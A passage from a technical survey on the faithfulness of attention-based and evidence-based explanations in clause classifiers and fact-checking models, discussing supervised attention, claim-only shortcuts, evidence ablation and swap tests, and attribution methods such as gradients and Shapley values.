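| Limitation of liability | 0.636 | 0.649 | 0.659 | 17.6% | 17.4% |
| Unilateral termination | 0.636 | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0% | 99.8% |

Supervision had its largest effect on termination clauses. The model went from using its memory for none of the unfair clauses to using it for nearly all of them, but F1 rose by only 0.002. A user of the supervised system would see a legal rationale beside almost every verdict, even though the system trained without this supervision classified the clauses about as well while apparently using no rationales.

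This shows that a model can reach the same level of accuracy without giving any rationale a high weight, but it doesn't prove that the supervised model ignores its rationales. We can infer little about the rationales from the lead over the support vector machine, 0.664 against 0.636, because the two classifiers differ in much more than memory.

### What counts as using the memory

The rationales may have influenced the verdict even when their reported use is 0%. The 2020 study gives no threshold for "use". In a later study with a similar design, Ruggeri and colleagues count a rationale as used if its weight exceeds 0.5, and they describe choosing the threshold as a problem. If the 2020 study used the same threshold, all 28 termination rationales could have had weights of 0.4 and still counted as unused. Sigmoid weights need not sum to 1, so these would add up to 11.2, more than eleven rationales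 with full weight. The weighted sum could then have a large effect on the verdict.

The later study has some evidence that small weights carry information. A memory network without supervision again used its memory for 0% of unfair termination clauses, this time in a sample of 30 contracts. The researchers still ranked the rationales by weight and computed the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct rationale. The result was 0.499, close to the supervised network's 0.536. However, a model could score well by ranking the rationales in the same order for every clause, with the most common first. The score therefore doesn't show that the small weights responded to the clause or affected the verdict.

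The margin loss helps explain the jump to 99.8%. Weights can't be negative, so an assigned rationale weighted 0.5 above the others must have a weight of at least 0.5. A model that satisfies the loss will therefore reach the later study's threshold almost automatically, whether or not its final layers respond to the rationales. In *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts*, the journal version of the 2020 study, Ruggeri and colleagues describe the result for termination clauses as over-use of the memory, caused by supervision that affected training too strongly.

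The weights could also influence the verdict regardless of the rationales' content. All clauses of one type share the same memory, so the weighted sum differs between them only because of the weights, which the model computes from the clause. A large weighted sum could become a signal for "unfair". Supervision may encourage this, because fair clauses have no gold rationale.

### Whether the top rationale was right

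Supervision changed which rationales ranked first. For unilateral changes, when the model used its memory, the top rationale was one the experts had assigned in 21.0 percent of cases without supervision and 85.0 percent with it. But always showing the most common rationale would have been right for 83.7 percent of unfair clauses.

The two figures also cover different sets of clauses, since the 85.0 percent leaves out clauses for which the model did not use its memory. If a system showed a rationale only when the model used its memory, it would give a correct top rationale for 0.872 × 0.850 = 74.1 percent of all unfair clauses on unilateral changes. The fourth column below repeats this calculation for the other types.

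| Clause type | Top rationale right when memory used, without supervision | Same, with supervision | Right as a share of all unfair clauses, with supervision | Always showing the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 54.8% | 74.1% | 40.5% | 69.8% |
| Unilateral changes | 21.0% | 85.0% | 74.1% | 83.7% |
| Content removal | 25.0% | 37.5% | 5.6% | 54.6% |
| Limitation of liability | 26.4% | 32.1% | 5.6% | 67.6% |
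| Unilateral termination | – | 38.7% | 38.6% | 38.8% |

Even among the clauses for which it used its memory, the supervised model clearly beat the constant display only on arbitration. Its results on unilateral changes and termination are what we would expect if it had learned mainly to favour the most common rationale, but they don't prove that it had.

Ruggeri and colleagues also report how often at least one of the selected rationales was right, which makes the models look better. Arbitration without supervision scored 96.8 percent, but it selected 84 percent of the available rationales on average, so it was very likely to include a correct one. With supervision, it selected half of them and included a correct one in 91.4 percent of cases. The smaller selection is more informative to a reader, despite the lower score.

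### The transformer version

In the 2021 study, Ruggeri and colleagues replaced the simple encoder with two transformers, BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT. They wrote that the stored knowledge "is not required, strictly speaking, to correctly address the task". An unfair clause already contains the words that make it unfair, and the rationales only describe kinds of unfairness in general terms.

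This study compared each transformer with and without a memory, a fairer comparison than the one with the support vector machine. The researchers used 30 of the 100 contracts to test how well the method works with little training data. The results for DistilBERT were as follows.

| Clause type | F1, no memory | F1, memory without supervision | F1, memory with supervision | Memory use, without supervision | Memory use, with supervision |
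|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.447 | 0.494 | 0.504 | 48.9% | 95.6% |
| Unilateral changes | 0.635 | 0.565 | 0.609 | 40.4% | 100% |
| Content removal | 0.620 | 0.639 | 0.670 | 32.8% | 100% |
| Limitation of liability | 0.670 | 0.664 | 0.686 | 49.7% | 100% |
| Unilateral termination | 0.748 | 0.705 | 0.737 | 22.3% | 100% |

DistilBERT did best without a memory on termination and unilateral change clauses, and with a supervised memory on the other three clause types. Supervision had no statistically significant effect on F1, but it significantly improved the choice of rationales. For termination clauses, the top rationale was correct in 43.8 percent of the cases where the model used its memory, up from 7.4 percent without supervision.

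In the same study's second task, models detect sentences that contain a claim, using a memory of evidence from Wikipedia. In one example, the claim is that natural theories explain religion well enough to make the existence of gods superfluous. The gold evidence is a passage on Freud's view of the psychology of religion. BERT with a supervised memory correctly detected the claim, but its top piece of evidence was the Catholic Church's teaching that reason can establish God's existence. That evidence is on the same subject but supports the opposite side, so it could not have been a good reason for the verdict.

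Ruggeri and colleagues accept attention as an explanation only in the sense of a "plausible, but not necessarily faithful" reconstruction of the decision. One of their methods for choosing which pieces to load into a small memory calculates the verdict loss with and without the memory for each training example. The difference measures how much the memory as a whole helped, which is part of what a test of faithfulness needs, but they used it only to set priorities for loading and did not report it as a test of the explanations.

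### ATTUN

Fact-checking depends more on outside knowledge than judging clauses does. *Refining Attention for Explainable and Noise-Robust Fact-Checking with Transformers* (Bussotti and Papotti, 2025) introduces ATTUN ("attention tuning"), a supervised method for this task. The model takes the claim and all the retrieved pieces as one text, and ATTUN combines the many attention weights for each piece in four steps.

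1. For each layer and head, it averages the attention between a piece's tokens and the tokens of the claim or of the whole input.
2. It divides this average by the corresponding figure for the claim's own tokens.
3. It puts the results for all layers and heads into one list.
4. A linear classifier turns the list into a score for whether the piece is useful.

The training loss adds the errors in the usefulness scores to the errors in the verdicts. Training finds the combination of attention heads that best matches the gold evidence, so developers don't have to choose a rule for averaging them. The model does not use the usefulness scores to calculate the verdict, but they can influence it during training, when the loss on the scores changes parameters that both outputs share.

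To test whether joint training helped, Bussotti and Papotti also trained the fact-checker independently and then fitted the linear classifier to its attention. They also tried SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values by running the model on many altered inputs. The four datasets were Feverous, with claims about text and tables in Wikipedia; SciFact, with scientific claims; FM2, with claims that players of an online game wrote to be hard to check; and AVeriTeC, with real-world claims.

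Evidence F1 measures how well the pieces a method marks as useful match the gold evidence. All the results below are for DeBERTa, a transformer that performed well as a fact-checker.

| Dataset | Verdict accuracy, separate training | Verdict accuracy, ATTUN | Evidence F1, SHAP | Evidence F1, separate training | Evidence F1, ATTUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feverous | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
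| SciFact | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| FM2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

ATTUN identified gold evidence much better than either alternative on every dataset. It also performed well when Bussotti and Papotti added random sentences to the FM2 evidence. Its score was 0.78 with a 100 percent addition and at least 0.69 with a 500 percent addition, while SHAP's fell from 0.53 to 0.42.

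Bussotti and Papotti present ATTUN's explanations as more faithful, but evidence F1 measures agreement with annotators, not faithfulness. Suppose a model refutes the claim about 1899 because it misread the sentence about Eiffel's company. A faithful explanation would cite that sentence and have an evidence F1 of 0, because the gold evidence is the sentence about 1889. Citing the 1889 sentence would score 1, even though the model's verdict didn't depend on it.

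SHAP's score of 0.29 on Feverous could mean that SHAP described the model badly, or that it correctly showed the model relying on text the annotators had not marked. Both of the other methods used a linear classifier trained on the gold evidence, while SHAP did not use that evidence. The comparison is fair for a developer who wants to find useful passages, but it cannot show which method best describes the model.

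The gold evidence itself may be an imperfect standard. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied automatic tests such as sufficiency to human-marked text in six datasets and concluded that both the human selections and the tests can fail to work as intended. On Feverous, the search found only 36 percent of the gold evidence, yet DeBERTa gave the correct verdict for 72 percent of claims. It probably based some of these verdicts on partial evidence, unmarked passages or the claim alone.

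The accuracy figures indicate indirectly whether ATTUN changed the verdicts. On Feverous and FM2, evidence F1 rose by 0.28 and 0.35 over separate training, but accuracy rose by only 0.01. Accuracy rose by 0.11 on AVeriTeC, and by 0.12 on SciFact with RoBERTa, another transformer. Joint training evidently affected the verdicts in the last two cases, but the figures do not show that the models used the gold evidence to reach them.

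Overall accuracy can also hide changes. With the language model Phi-4 mini on AVeriTeC, evidence F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.77 while accuracy stayed at 0.78. But F1 for "not enough information" fell from 0.60 to 0, meaning the model got none of those claims right. A model that had learned to depend on its evidence should have become better at identifying when evidence was insufficient. The test set had only about 40 such claims, so this is weak evidence against the idea that better evidence labels always mean better use of evidence.

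### Trained attention in sentiment analysis

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) tested plausibility and faithfulness separately. Their models predicted the attitude of one person or thing towards another in a sentence. In "I respect my collaborator", the attitude is positive, and "respect" is the word annotators marked as evidence. A recurrent network encoded the words, and the researchers trained the model's softmax attention weights to favour the marked words.

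They used two datasets. MPQA contains opinions in news texts, and GFBF contains statements that one thing is good or bad for another. On MPQA, they showed people the attention weights of a trained and an untrained model and collected about 700 judgements. People judged the trained attention sensible 93.3 percent of the time and the untrained attention 87.9 percent. They preferred the trained attention in 34.7 percent of comparisons and the untrained in 18.0 percent, and the rest were draws.

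To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced each word in turn with a placeholder to find the most influential word, the one whose loss most reduced the model's confidence in its prediction. They then ranked the words from most to least attention, counted how many ranked above the most influential word, and added up the attention on them. If attention were unrelated to influence, this sum would average about 0.5. The models had been trained with the same placeholder, which replaced 6 percent of the words at random.

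On MPQA, going through the words from most to least attention, it took an average of 16.98 checks to reach the most influential word, and the words ranked above it had 0.688 of the attention. By this measure, the trained attention was a worse guide to the model's reasons than chance, even though people found it sensible 93.3 percent of the time.

The result was the opposite on the GFBF dataset, where training made attention both more plausible and more faithful. For correct predictions, training reduced the average number of checks from 8.46 to 2.02 and the attention on the words above from 0.78 to 0.10. Training on just 100 marked examples reduced the checks almost as much, to 2.06.

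Zhong and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the annotations. The marked passages in GFBF average fewer than two words, while those in MPQA average more than four and include redundant words, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Training then puts attention on words the model does not need. The same could happen in fact-checking if annotators mark a long passage when one sentence settles the claim. However, the number of checks may not apply to a fact-checker that encodes its knowledge pieces separately.

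*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compares two classifiers of film reviews that encode each sentence separately and add up the weighted results. The first learned its sentence weights from human annotations, and the second learned them without annotations. For 166 reviews that both had classified correctly, people compared the three top-weighted sentences from each classifier. They found the first classifier's sentences better for 43.47 percent of the reviews, the second's better for 20.48 percent, and the two equal for the rest.

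When both models were wrong, the supervised model tended to show sentences that supported the wrong verdict, while the unsupervised model showed more sentences that supported the right verdict. The published accuracies imply only about nine such reviews, and Strout and colleagues call the analysis too small to be conclusive. If the pattern is general, though, supervision could remove a useful sign that the model is wrong, such as a "negative" verdict beside three sentences of praise.

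### Whether joint training changes what the model relies on

The best defense of supervised attention is that training can change how the model reaches its verdicts as well as the attention weights it displays. If the attention loss makes a classifier attend to the right sentence, the classifier may come to rely on that sentence for its verdicts. Bussotti and Papotti similarly argue that joint training discourages shortcuts, because a model that classifies claims using misleading signals will have difficulty labeling the evidence.

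The GFBF results support this reply directly, because the words with the most attention became the words that mattered most to the prediction. The reply is also plausible for ATTUN, because the attention loss alters weights throughout the transformer, and the vectors that determine the verdict depend on those weights.

But a large network can also learn two tasks partly separately. Some attention heads could identify the useful evidence while others pass information about the claim to the verdict. The model would then label the evidence well but still use the shortcut of predicting the verdict from the claim.

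Higher accuracy doesn't show that attention is faithful either. On MPQA, trained attention raised accuracy in classifying known relations from 62.4 to 68.7 percent, yet the attention remained unfaithful. ATTUN's accuracy gains could likewise come from some other benefit of the additional training.

To test directly whether attention supervision changes what a model relies on, researchers could train two copies of a classifier from the same starting point on the same claims, one with the attention loss and one without. For each new claim, they would remove the gold evidence, including any duplicates, and measure how far the probability of the original verdict falls. They would then repeat this with the same number of other pieces. If supervision changed what the model relies on, removing the gold evidence should lower the probability more in the supervised copy, without an equal increase in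 the effect of removing other pieces. If the gold evidence gained attention but removing it had the same effect in both copies, supervision would have changed the attention weights without changing how much the model relies on that evidence.

Training a third copy with an attention loss that favours a randomly chosen piece for each claim, instead of the gold evidence, would make the result easier to interpret. If this copy gave equally accurate verdicts while attending to irrelevant pieces, its attention could evidently change with little effect on the verdict. Neither the unfair-clause studies nor the ATTUN study reports such a comparison.

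Developers can also train models to connect evidence and verdict more closely. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes work that trains attention with losses based on tests of faithfulness, such as sufficiency, rather than only on agreement with people. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) went further and had a model solve the task from each candidate piece of text separately. The model learns to give high scores to the pieces from which it solves the task best, and researchers can then use gold evidence to steer it towards the pieces people would choose. It was competitive with an ordinary BERT classifier on three datasets.

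In this design, the model reaches a separate verdict from each piece of evidence, and supervision trains it to select among the pieces. Each displayed piece therefore comes with the verdict the model reached from it. But if the model reads each piece together with the claim, the claim could still determine all of the verdicts.

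## Whether the verdict depends on the retrieved knowledge

Supervised attention can rank the right piece first, but a ranking only shows how the pieces compare with one another, not whether any of them affected the verdict. A verdict depends on the retrieved knowledge if removing the pieces or changing their content would change it. If a classifier would refute the Eiffel Tower claim whatever its search returned, no ranking of the pieces can explain the verdict.

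A simple measure of dependence extends the removal effect to all the pieces at once:

D = p(K) − p(no pieces).

D is 0.24 for the Eiffel Tower claim but only 0.07 in the earlier version with a direct path of +2, although the attention weights are identical in both.

D can also be low because pieces cancel each other out. If one piece adds 1 to the logit and another subtracts 1, the output is the same as with no pieces, although deleting just one of them would change the output. A researcher who finds a low D should therefore also change the content of the pieces.

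A classifier can reach a verdict without using the retrieved knowledge. It can rely on clues in the claim's wording, such as a negation that was common among false claims in training, or on facts it learned in training, such as a completion date. Those facts may well be correct, but the wording clues stop working when people phrase their claims differently.

### Clues in the wording

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims, made by altering sentences from Wikipedia and labelled by annotators as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims without any evidence. It reached 61.7 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent for always giving the most common label. One of the best systems with access to evidence scored only about 8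 points higher than BERT.

The researchers found phrases that predicted the label. In the training data, 83 percent of the uses of "did not" and 88 percent of the uses of "failed to" were in refuted claims, because annotators often made a false claim by negating a true one. To see how much stored knowledge contributed, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only classifier twice, once with word vectors learned from a large text collection and once with random vectors. Accuracy was 57.3 percent with the learned vectors and 54.1 percent with the random ones, so most of the classifier's success probably came from the wording of the claims.

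Evidence still helped on FEVER. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 61.5 percent when trained and tested on the claims alone, and 88.9 percent with evidence. When the "not enough information" claims were removed, the scores were 79.1 and 92.2 percent, so the model could judge most of the remaining claims correctly without evidence.

Trained classifiers can follow such clues closely. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, had a language model rewrite texts in simple or complex words while keeping their meaning. They linked word choice to truth in the training data and reversed the link in the test data. A DeBERTa detector's average accuracy across 16 datasets fell from 80.2 to 6.4 percent. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so the detector must have followed the clue almost every time. The accuracy of two language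 models without this training changed by less than 2 points. The researchers had made the clue unusually reliable, and these detectors retrieve no evidence, so the result shows that training can produce this problem, not how common it is.

### Stored knowledge and the claim-only test

*FEVEROUS* (2021) found no strong association between the words of a claim and its label in its dataset. Yet *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that every language model it tested beat chance on FEVEROUS and two other datasets when given only the claim. Since the wording of FEVEROUS claims offers few clues, stored knowledge is the more likely explanation for that dataset. Gold evidence raised accuracy on FEVEROUS by up to 20 points, so the models did not already know everything they needed.

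How well models can check claims using only stored knowledge varies widely. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 without retrieval averaged 84.0 out of 100 across nine datasets, while a retrieval method with the small model Phi-4-mini averaged 76.5. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4o without evidence reached 53.2 percent accuracy, while a system that searched the web reached 76.4 percent.

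Researchers run the claim-only test in two ways. They can train a separate classifier on claims alone, which shows how well the wording and stored knowledge predict a dataset's labels. Or they can give a trained model a claim without any knowledge pieces, which shows what verdict it reaches without them. A high score on either test means that a model can predict the labels well without evidence, but it doesn't show that a model ignores evidence when it has some.

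Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested two versions of Llama 3.1 with and without retrieved evidence. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, the models were less accurate with the evidence than with the claim alone, so the evidence must have changed some verdicts, more often for the worse. Replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across models.

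A model's accuracy can also be the same with and without evidence even when the evidence changes many of its verdicts. Suppose a model with two possible verdicts is right on 80 of 100 claims in both cases. The evidence may have changed no verdicts, or it may have corrected all 20 errors and introduced 20 new ones, changing 40 verdicts. Researchers therefore need to compare the verdicts claim by claim.

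### Removing the evidence in rounds

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the evidence that a model had cited.

1. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It gives a verdict and cites the sentences that support it.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again.
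3. They repeat the deletion until they have done it four times.

The test includes only claims that the original evidence supports or refutes. Once that evidence is gone, a model that relies on it should answer "not enough information". The researchers measured its immediate sensitivity,

IS = 1 − a₁/a₀,

where a₀ is the share of claims with the correct original verdict before any deletion and a₁ is the share after the first. A model that abandons all its correct verdicts scores 100 percent. The table gives the results on FEVER, with the shares after deletion calculated from the published scores.

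| Model | Correct with all sentences | Same verdict still given after first deletion | After fourth deletion | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training on FEVER | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 10.8% |
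| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with REAL | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% |

Ordinary training on FEVER made Llama the most accurate model in the table and by far the least sensitive to losing its evidence. After four deletions, it still gave the correct original verdict for nearly 86 percent of the claims.

Deng and colleagues attribute this persistence mainly to stored knowledge, but the experiment leaves other explanations open. They left out FEVER's "not enough information" claims, so ordinary training included no examples where the model should abstain. That explains why it kept giving verdicts, but not why so many were correct. Clues in the claims' wording could explain much of that accuracy, since a classifier that sees only the claim gets 79 percent on the two-label version of FEVER.

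Some evidence may also have survived the deletions. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims written by experts, the same model still gave the correct verdict for about 76 percent of claims after four rounds of deletion. FEVER's telltale phrases are less likely to explain this result. The model had initially cited only 43 percent of the gold sentences, so it may have based its later verdicts on sentences it never cited.

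The researchers also compared the models' internal states. On three of the four datasets, the original Llama model's state moved towards the state it had with no evidence. This fits their explanation, but deleting sentences also makes the input more like one without evidence, so some movement in that direction would be unsurprising.

### Training a model to abstain

REAL, short for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, is the remedy that Deng and colleagues propose. It shows the model each training claim twice. With all the sentences S, the model should give the correct verdict and cite the gold evidence. With the gold evidence removed, it should answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. The loss adds the two parts:

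loss = −ln P(verdict, evidence | claim, S) − ln P(not enough information, no evidence | claim, S without evidence).

This avoids teaching a model to keep its verdict after the evidence is removed. It only works if the second input lacks evidence, and annotators often stop marking evidence once they have enough to settle a claim. The researchers therefore had three language models look for further evidence and added the sentences that a majority chose.

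On FEVER, REAL raised immediate sensitivity from 10.8 to 99.1 percent and lowered accuracy by half a point compared with ordinary training. Without further training, sensitivity was also 92 to 96 percent on three other datasets. Accuracy stayed about the same on SciFact and on claims about COVID-19 but was almost 10 points lower on Climate-FEVER, at 74.9 against 84.5 percent.

REAL trains models on nearly the same task that the deletion test measures, so a high score is weaker evidence than it seems that the verdict depends on the retrieved knowledge. A model could learn to check only whether a relevant sentence is present, answering from memory if one is and abstaining if not. It would be perfectly sensitive to deletion, but the sentence's content would not affect whether the verdict is "supported" or "refuted". For the Eiffel Tower claim, it would need a sentence about the completion date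 before answering, but it would give the same verdict whatever the date was.

### Swapping the evidence

To detect such a model, a researcher can keep the claim fixed and replace the evidence with a passage that should reverse the verdict. For the claim about 1899, the new sentence would read "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899." A model that bases its verdict on the content of the evidence switches from "refuted" to "supported", while one that only needs a sentence to be present before it answers keeps "refuted".

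Schuster and colleagues built a test set on this principle in 2019. For example, FEVER contains the claim that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, with evidence that he belonged to a street gang from Los Angeles. The researchers wrote new evidence that he never left Cuba and a new claim that he moved to California at 15. Combining both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs. Each claim is supported once and refuted once, so the claim alone predicts the label no better than chance.

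They made 956 pairs from 239 original ones. Two people checked 285 of these and agreed with the intended label for 94 percent. On the new pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 to 58.3 percent, and the leading FEVER system's fell from 81.8 to 58.7 percent. Giving more weight to training examples that ran against the telltale phrases raised BERT's accuracy only to 61.6 percent. Both classifiers received the evidence and had seemed to use it well, but when the evidence changed, their verdicts often didn't match it. Stored knowledge may have contributed, since some of the new evidence contradicts the real world.

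Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, ran matched swaps on FEVER with GPT-2, a small, old language model. They trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal vectors, averaged over the evidence, the claim or the full text. They then changed the evidence but kept the claim the same.

| Vectors used | Followed the new evidence | Kept the old label |
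|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 45.8% | 23.4% |
| Claim only | 33.8% | 46.0% |
| Full text | 34.4% | 44.6% |

The remaining predictions were the third label. The classifiers that used the claim's vectors were more accurate on ordinary examples, at about 84 percent against 44 percent, but kept the old label more often. Even the claim's vectors contain some information from the evidence, because the evidence comes first and the model can attend back to it. The more accurate classifiers thus responded less to the evidence, as in Deng and colleagues' test.

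A second experiment, on a small transformer trained from scratch, gave the opposite result: the full-text classifier followed the new evidence in 98.2 percent of cases. Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute its success to the correlation between claims and labels, but this can't explain why the label changes when the claim stays the same. All these figures also describe classifiers added to the models, and the models' own verdicts may behave differently. The swaps therefore support the method better than they support any general claim about how far language models follow their evidence.

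A swap is informative only if the new passage really justifies the new verdict. Implausible changes pose another difficulty, because a model that rejects an absurd date may still follow plausible evidence. In the earlier experiment by Abbas and colleagues, who changed dates by varying amounts, one model kept its original answer more often when the change was larger.

### BiMind's measure for a single input

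The tests so far mostly yield averages, but a reader wants to know about one verdict. Zhang, Vraga and colleagues (2026), in *BiMind*, designed a detector of incorrect information with two output layers, or heads. One receives the text alone, and the other receives the text after retrieved knowledge has modified its vector. For an input x with the correct label y, their measure, called Value-of-eXperience, is

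VoX(x) = z_E(y) − z₀(y),

where z_E(y) is the logit for the correct label from the head with knowledge and z₀(y) is the one from the head without it. They interpret a positive value as knowledge making the model more confident in the correct label.

| Dataset | Accuracy without knowledge | Accuracy with knowledge | Mean VoX | Inputs with positive VoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCOVery | 85.2% | 87.2% | +0.47 | 84.2% |
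| MM COVID | 81.7% | 90.5% | +0.97 | 83.3% |
| MC Fake | 86.5% | 87.4% | −0.08 | 39.9% |
| LIAR | 59.9% | 57.7% | +0.07 | 60.6% |

On MC Fake, accuracy rose although the mean VoX was negative, and on LIAR it fell although the mean was positive. This can happen because confidence depends on the gap between the logits of the possible labels, while VoX uses the logit of only one label. If the head without knowledge gives the correct and incorrect labels logits of 2 and 1, and the head with knowledge gives them 3 and 2, VoX is +1, but the probability of the correct label is 0.73 with either head.

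Comparing the gaps would fix this, and using the predicted label instead of the correct one would make the measure usable on new claims. But it would still measure how much the knowledge contributes, not whether the verdict depends on it. In the Eiffel Tower example, the pieces add 0.98 to the logit whether the direct path is −0.5 or +2, but they change the verdict only when it is −0.5. A developer also needs to know what the model would have concluded without the knowledge.

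The gate that combines BiMind's two heads gives the head without knowledge an average weight of only 0.04 on ReCOVery. The other head receives the text as well as the knowledge, so its weight of 0.96 doesn't measure how much of the verdict comes from knowledge. Zhang and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean an average of the most similar texts in the training set, so a positive VoX does not show that the model found a fact that settles the claim.

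### When memory and passage agree

Swaps show which source a model follows when its memory and a passage conflict. But in ordinary use the two often agree, and the output then looks the same whichever one the model used. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) name this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. A model that has learned the tower's completion date from Wikipedia and then retrieves the same page could refute the claim about 1899 without using the page.

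They looked for traces of the difference inside the model by running it with and without a passage, measuring how far its internal vectors moved in selected layers, and training a classifier on these movements. The classifier predicts whether the passage was probably in the model's training data. They tested nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 short Wikipedia passages, some from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018.

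The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the models. The best methods that used only the probability of the text scored 0.55 to 0.60. The results were similar when the passages were matched by topic, but the familiar passages were still older. On another benchmark, the method scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to how that benchmark separates the two groups.

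Even a perfect score would not show where an answer came from. The method detects whether a model has probably seen a passage before. If it has, it could answer from memory, but it may still take its answer from the passage. It may also answer from memory when the passage is unfamiliar but resembles its training data. The researchers say that they cannot certify the source of any single output, and that finding no difference would not show that a model uses its context reliably. They propose experiments that force a model to use one source or the other, so that the source is known.

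### When the model already knows the answer

A model that has learned when the Eiffel Tower was completed seems right to refute the claim about 1899 with or without a passage, even if the passage gives a false date. On this view, a test that scores a model higher for abandoning a correct verdict penalises it for having accurate knowledge.

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, build this view into their test. They first asked seven language models for a verdict on each claim several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. They then supplied misleading evidence if the verdict was correct and accurate evidence if it was wrong. Success meant keeping a correct verdict or changing a wrong one.

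When given misleading evidence, DeepSeek-V3 kept 72 percent of its confident correct verdicts, GPT-4o-mini 40 percent and Llama3-8B 30 percent. Accurate evidence corrected only 25 to 44 percent of the models' confident errors. Stored knowledge can therefore lead a model to keep its verdict despite contrary evidence, whether or not that verdict is correct.

Sun and colleagues ask whether the verdict is right, which is a separate question from whether the displayed passage explains it. If the model would have refuted the claim about 1899 without the sentence about 1889, that sentence justifies the verdict but did not cause it. The explanation "Refuted, because the tower was completed in 1889" would then mislead readers about why the model reached its verdict, even though the date is a good reason to reject the claim.

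Here the model's stored knowledge acts like a duplicate of the retrieved passage that nobody can delete. If the verdict stays the same after the passage is deleted, the model may still have used the passage, just as it may have used either of two identical sentences. But the unchanged verdict does show that the passage was unnecessary, so the verdict did not depend on it.

The distinction matters in practice when facts change. Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until July 2019. A system that relies on her Wikipedia page should change its verdict once someone updates the page. A system that relies on memory may keep supporting the claim, even though it had shown readers the page and so given them reason to expect the verdict to change with it.

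## Testing and correcting attention weights with removal experiments

Swapping or removing a knowledge piece shows whether a verdict depends on it, which an attention weight does not show. In 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention to score the parts of an input by their influence when other methods exist for that purpose. They pointed out that researchers sometimes test attention weights by comparing them with gradients, which raises the question of why they don't just use the gradients. Their argument concerned developers who want faithful scores, and they accepted that attention might still be useful to other users with other aims.

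### Gradients, removal and SHAP

The alternatives differ mainly in how many times they run the model. A gradient needs one forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which computes how the output responds to small changes in each input. Bastings and Filippova distinguish this sensitivity from an input's contribution to the output, which developers can estimate by multiplying the gradient by the input. Gradients can be close to zero when the model assigns its answer a probability near 1, so a variant called integrated gradients averages them over several steps between a blank input and the real one.

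Removing n pieces one at a time takes n + 1 forward passes. Exact Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, require the output for every subset of the pieces, which means 32 subsets for five pieces and 1,024 for ten.

For the Eiffel Tower claim, the methods give these scores, all measured on the logit for "refuted".

| Knowledge piece | Attention weight | Gradient | Fall in logit on removal | Shapley value |
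|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paris | 0.665 | −0.65 | −1.95 | −1.14 |
| 2. The date | 0.245 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 2.33 |
| 3. The company | 0.090 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Passes through the model | 1 forward | 1 forward, 1 backward | 4 forward | 8 forward |

All three alternatives put the date first and show that the sentence about Paris counts against the verdict. The gradient here is the rate at which the logit rises with a piece's matching score:

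∂logit/∂sᵢ = aᵢ(pᵢ − P),

where pᵢ is the push of piece i and P the weighted average of all the pushes. Removing the piece multiplies the same difference by aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ) instead of aᵢ. The gradient is therefore too small by a factor of 1 − aᵢ, which hardly matters for the company but makes the effect of Paris look a third of its real size. A gradient describes small changes, and taking away two thirds of the attention is a large one.

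Removing each of ten retrieved passages in turn takes eleven forward passes, including one with nothing removed. That is practical in many settings, and a developer may not need a more sophisticated method. The amount of computation becomes a problem when the parts are the sentences or words of long documents. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) developed an algorithm that estimates the effects of all single removals together. It treats each part as something that can be partly switched off and uses derivatives in random directions to estimate how the output responds. The number of evaluations grows with √(log(1/ε))/ε, where ε sets the size of the error, and doesn't depend on the length of the input. Leaving out constant factors, an ε of 0.01 gives about 215 evaluations, so the method saves computation only for inputs with many more parts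 than that.

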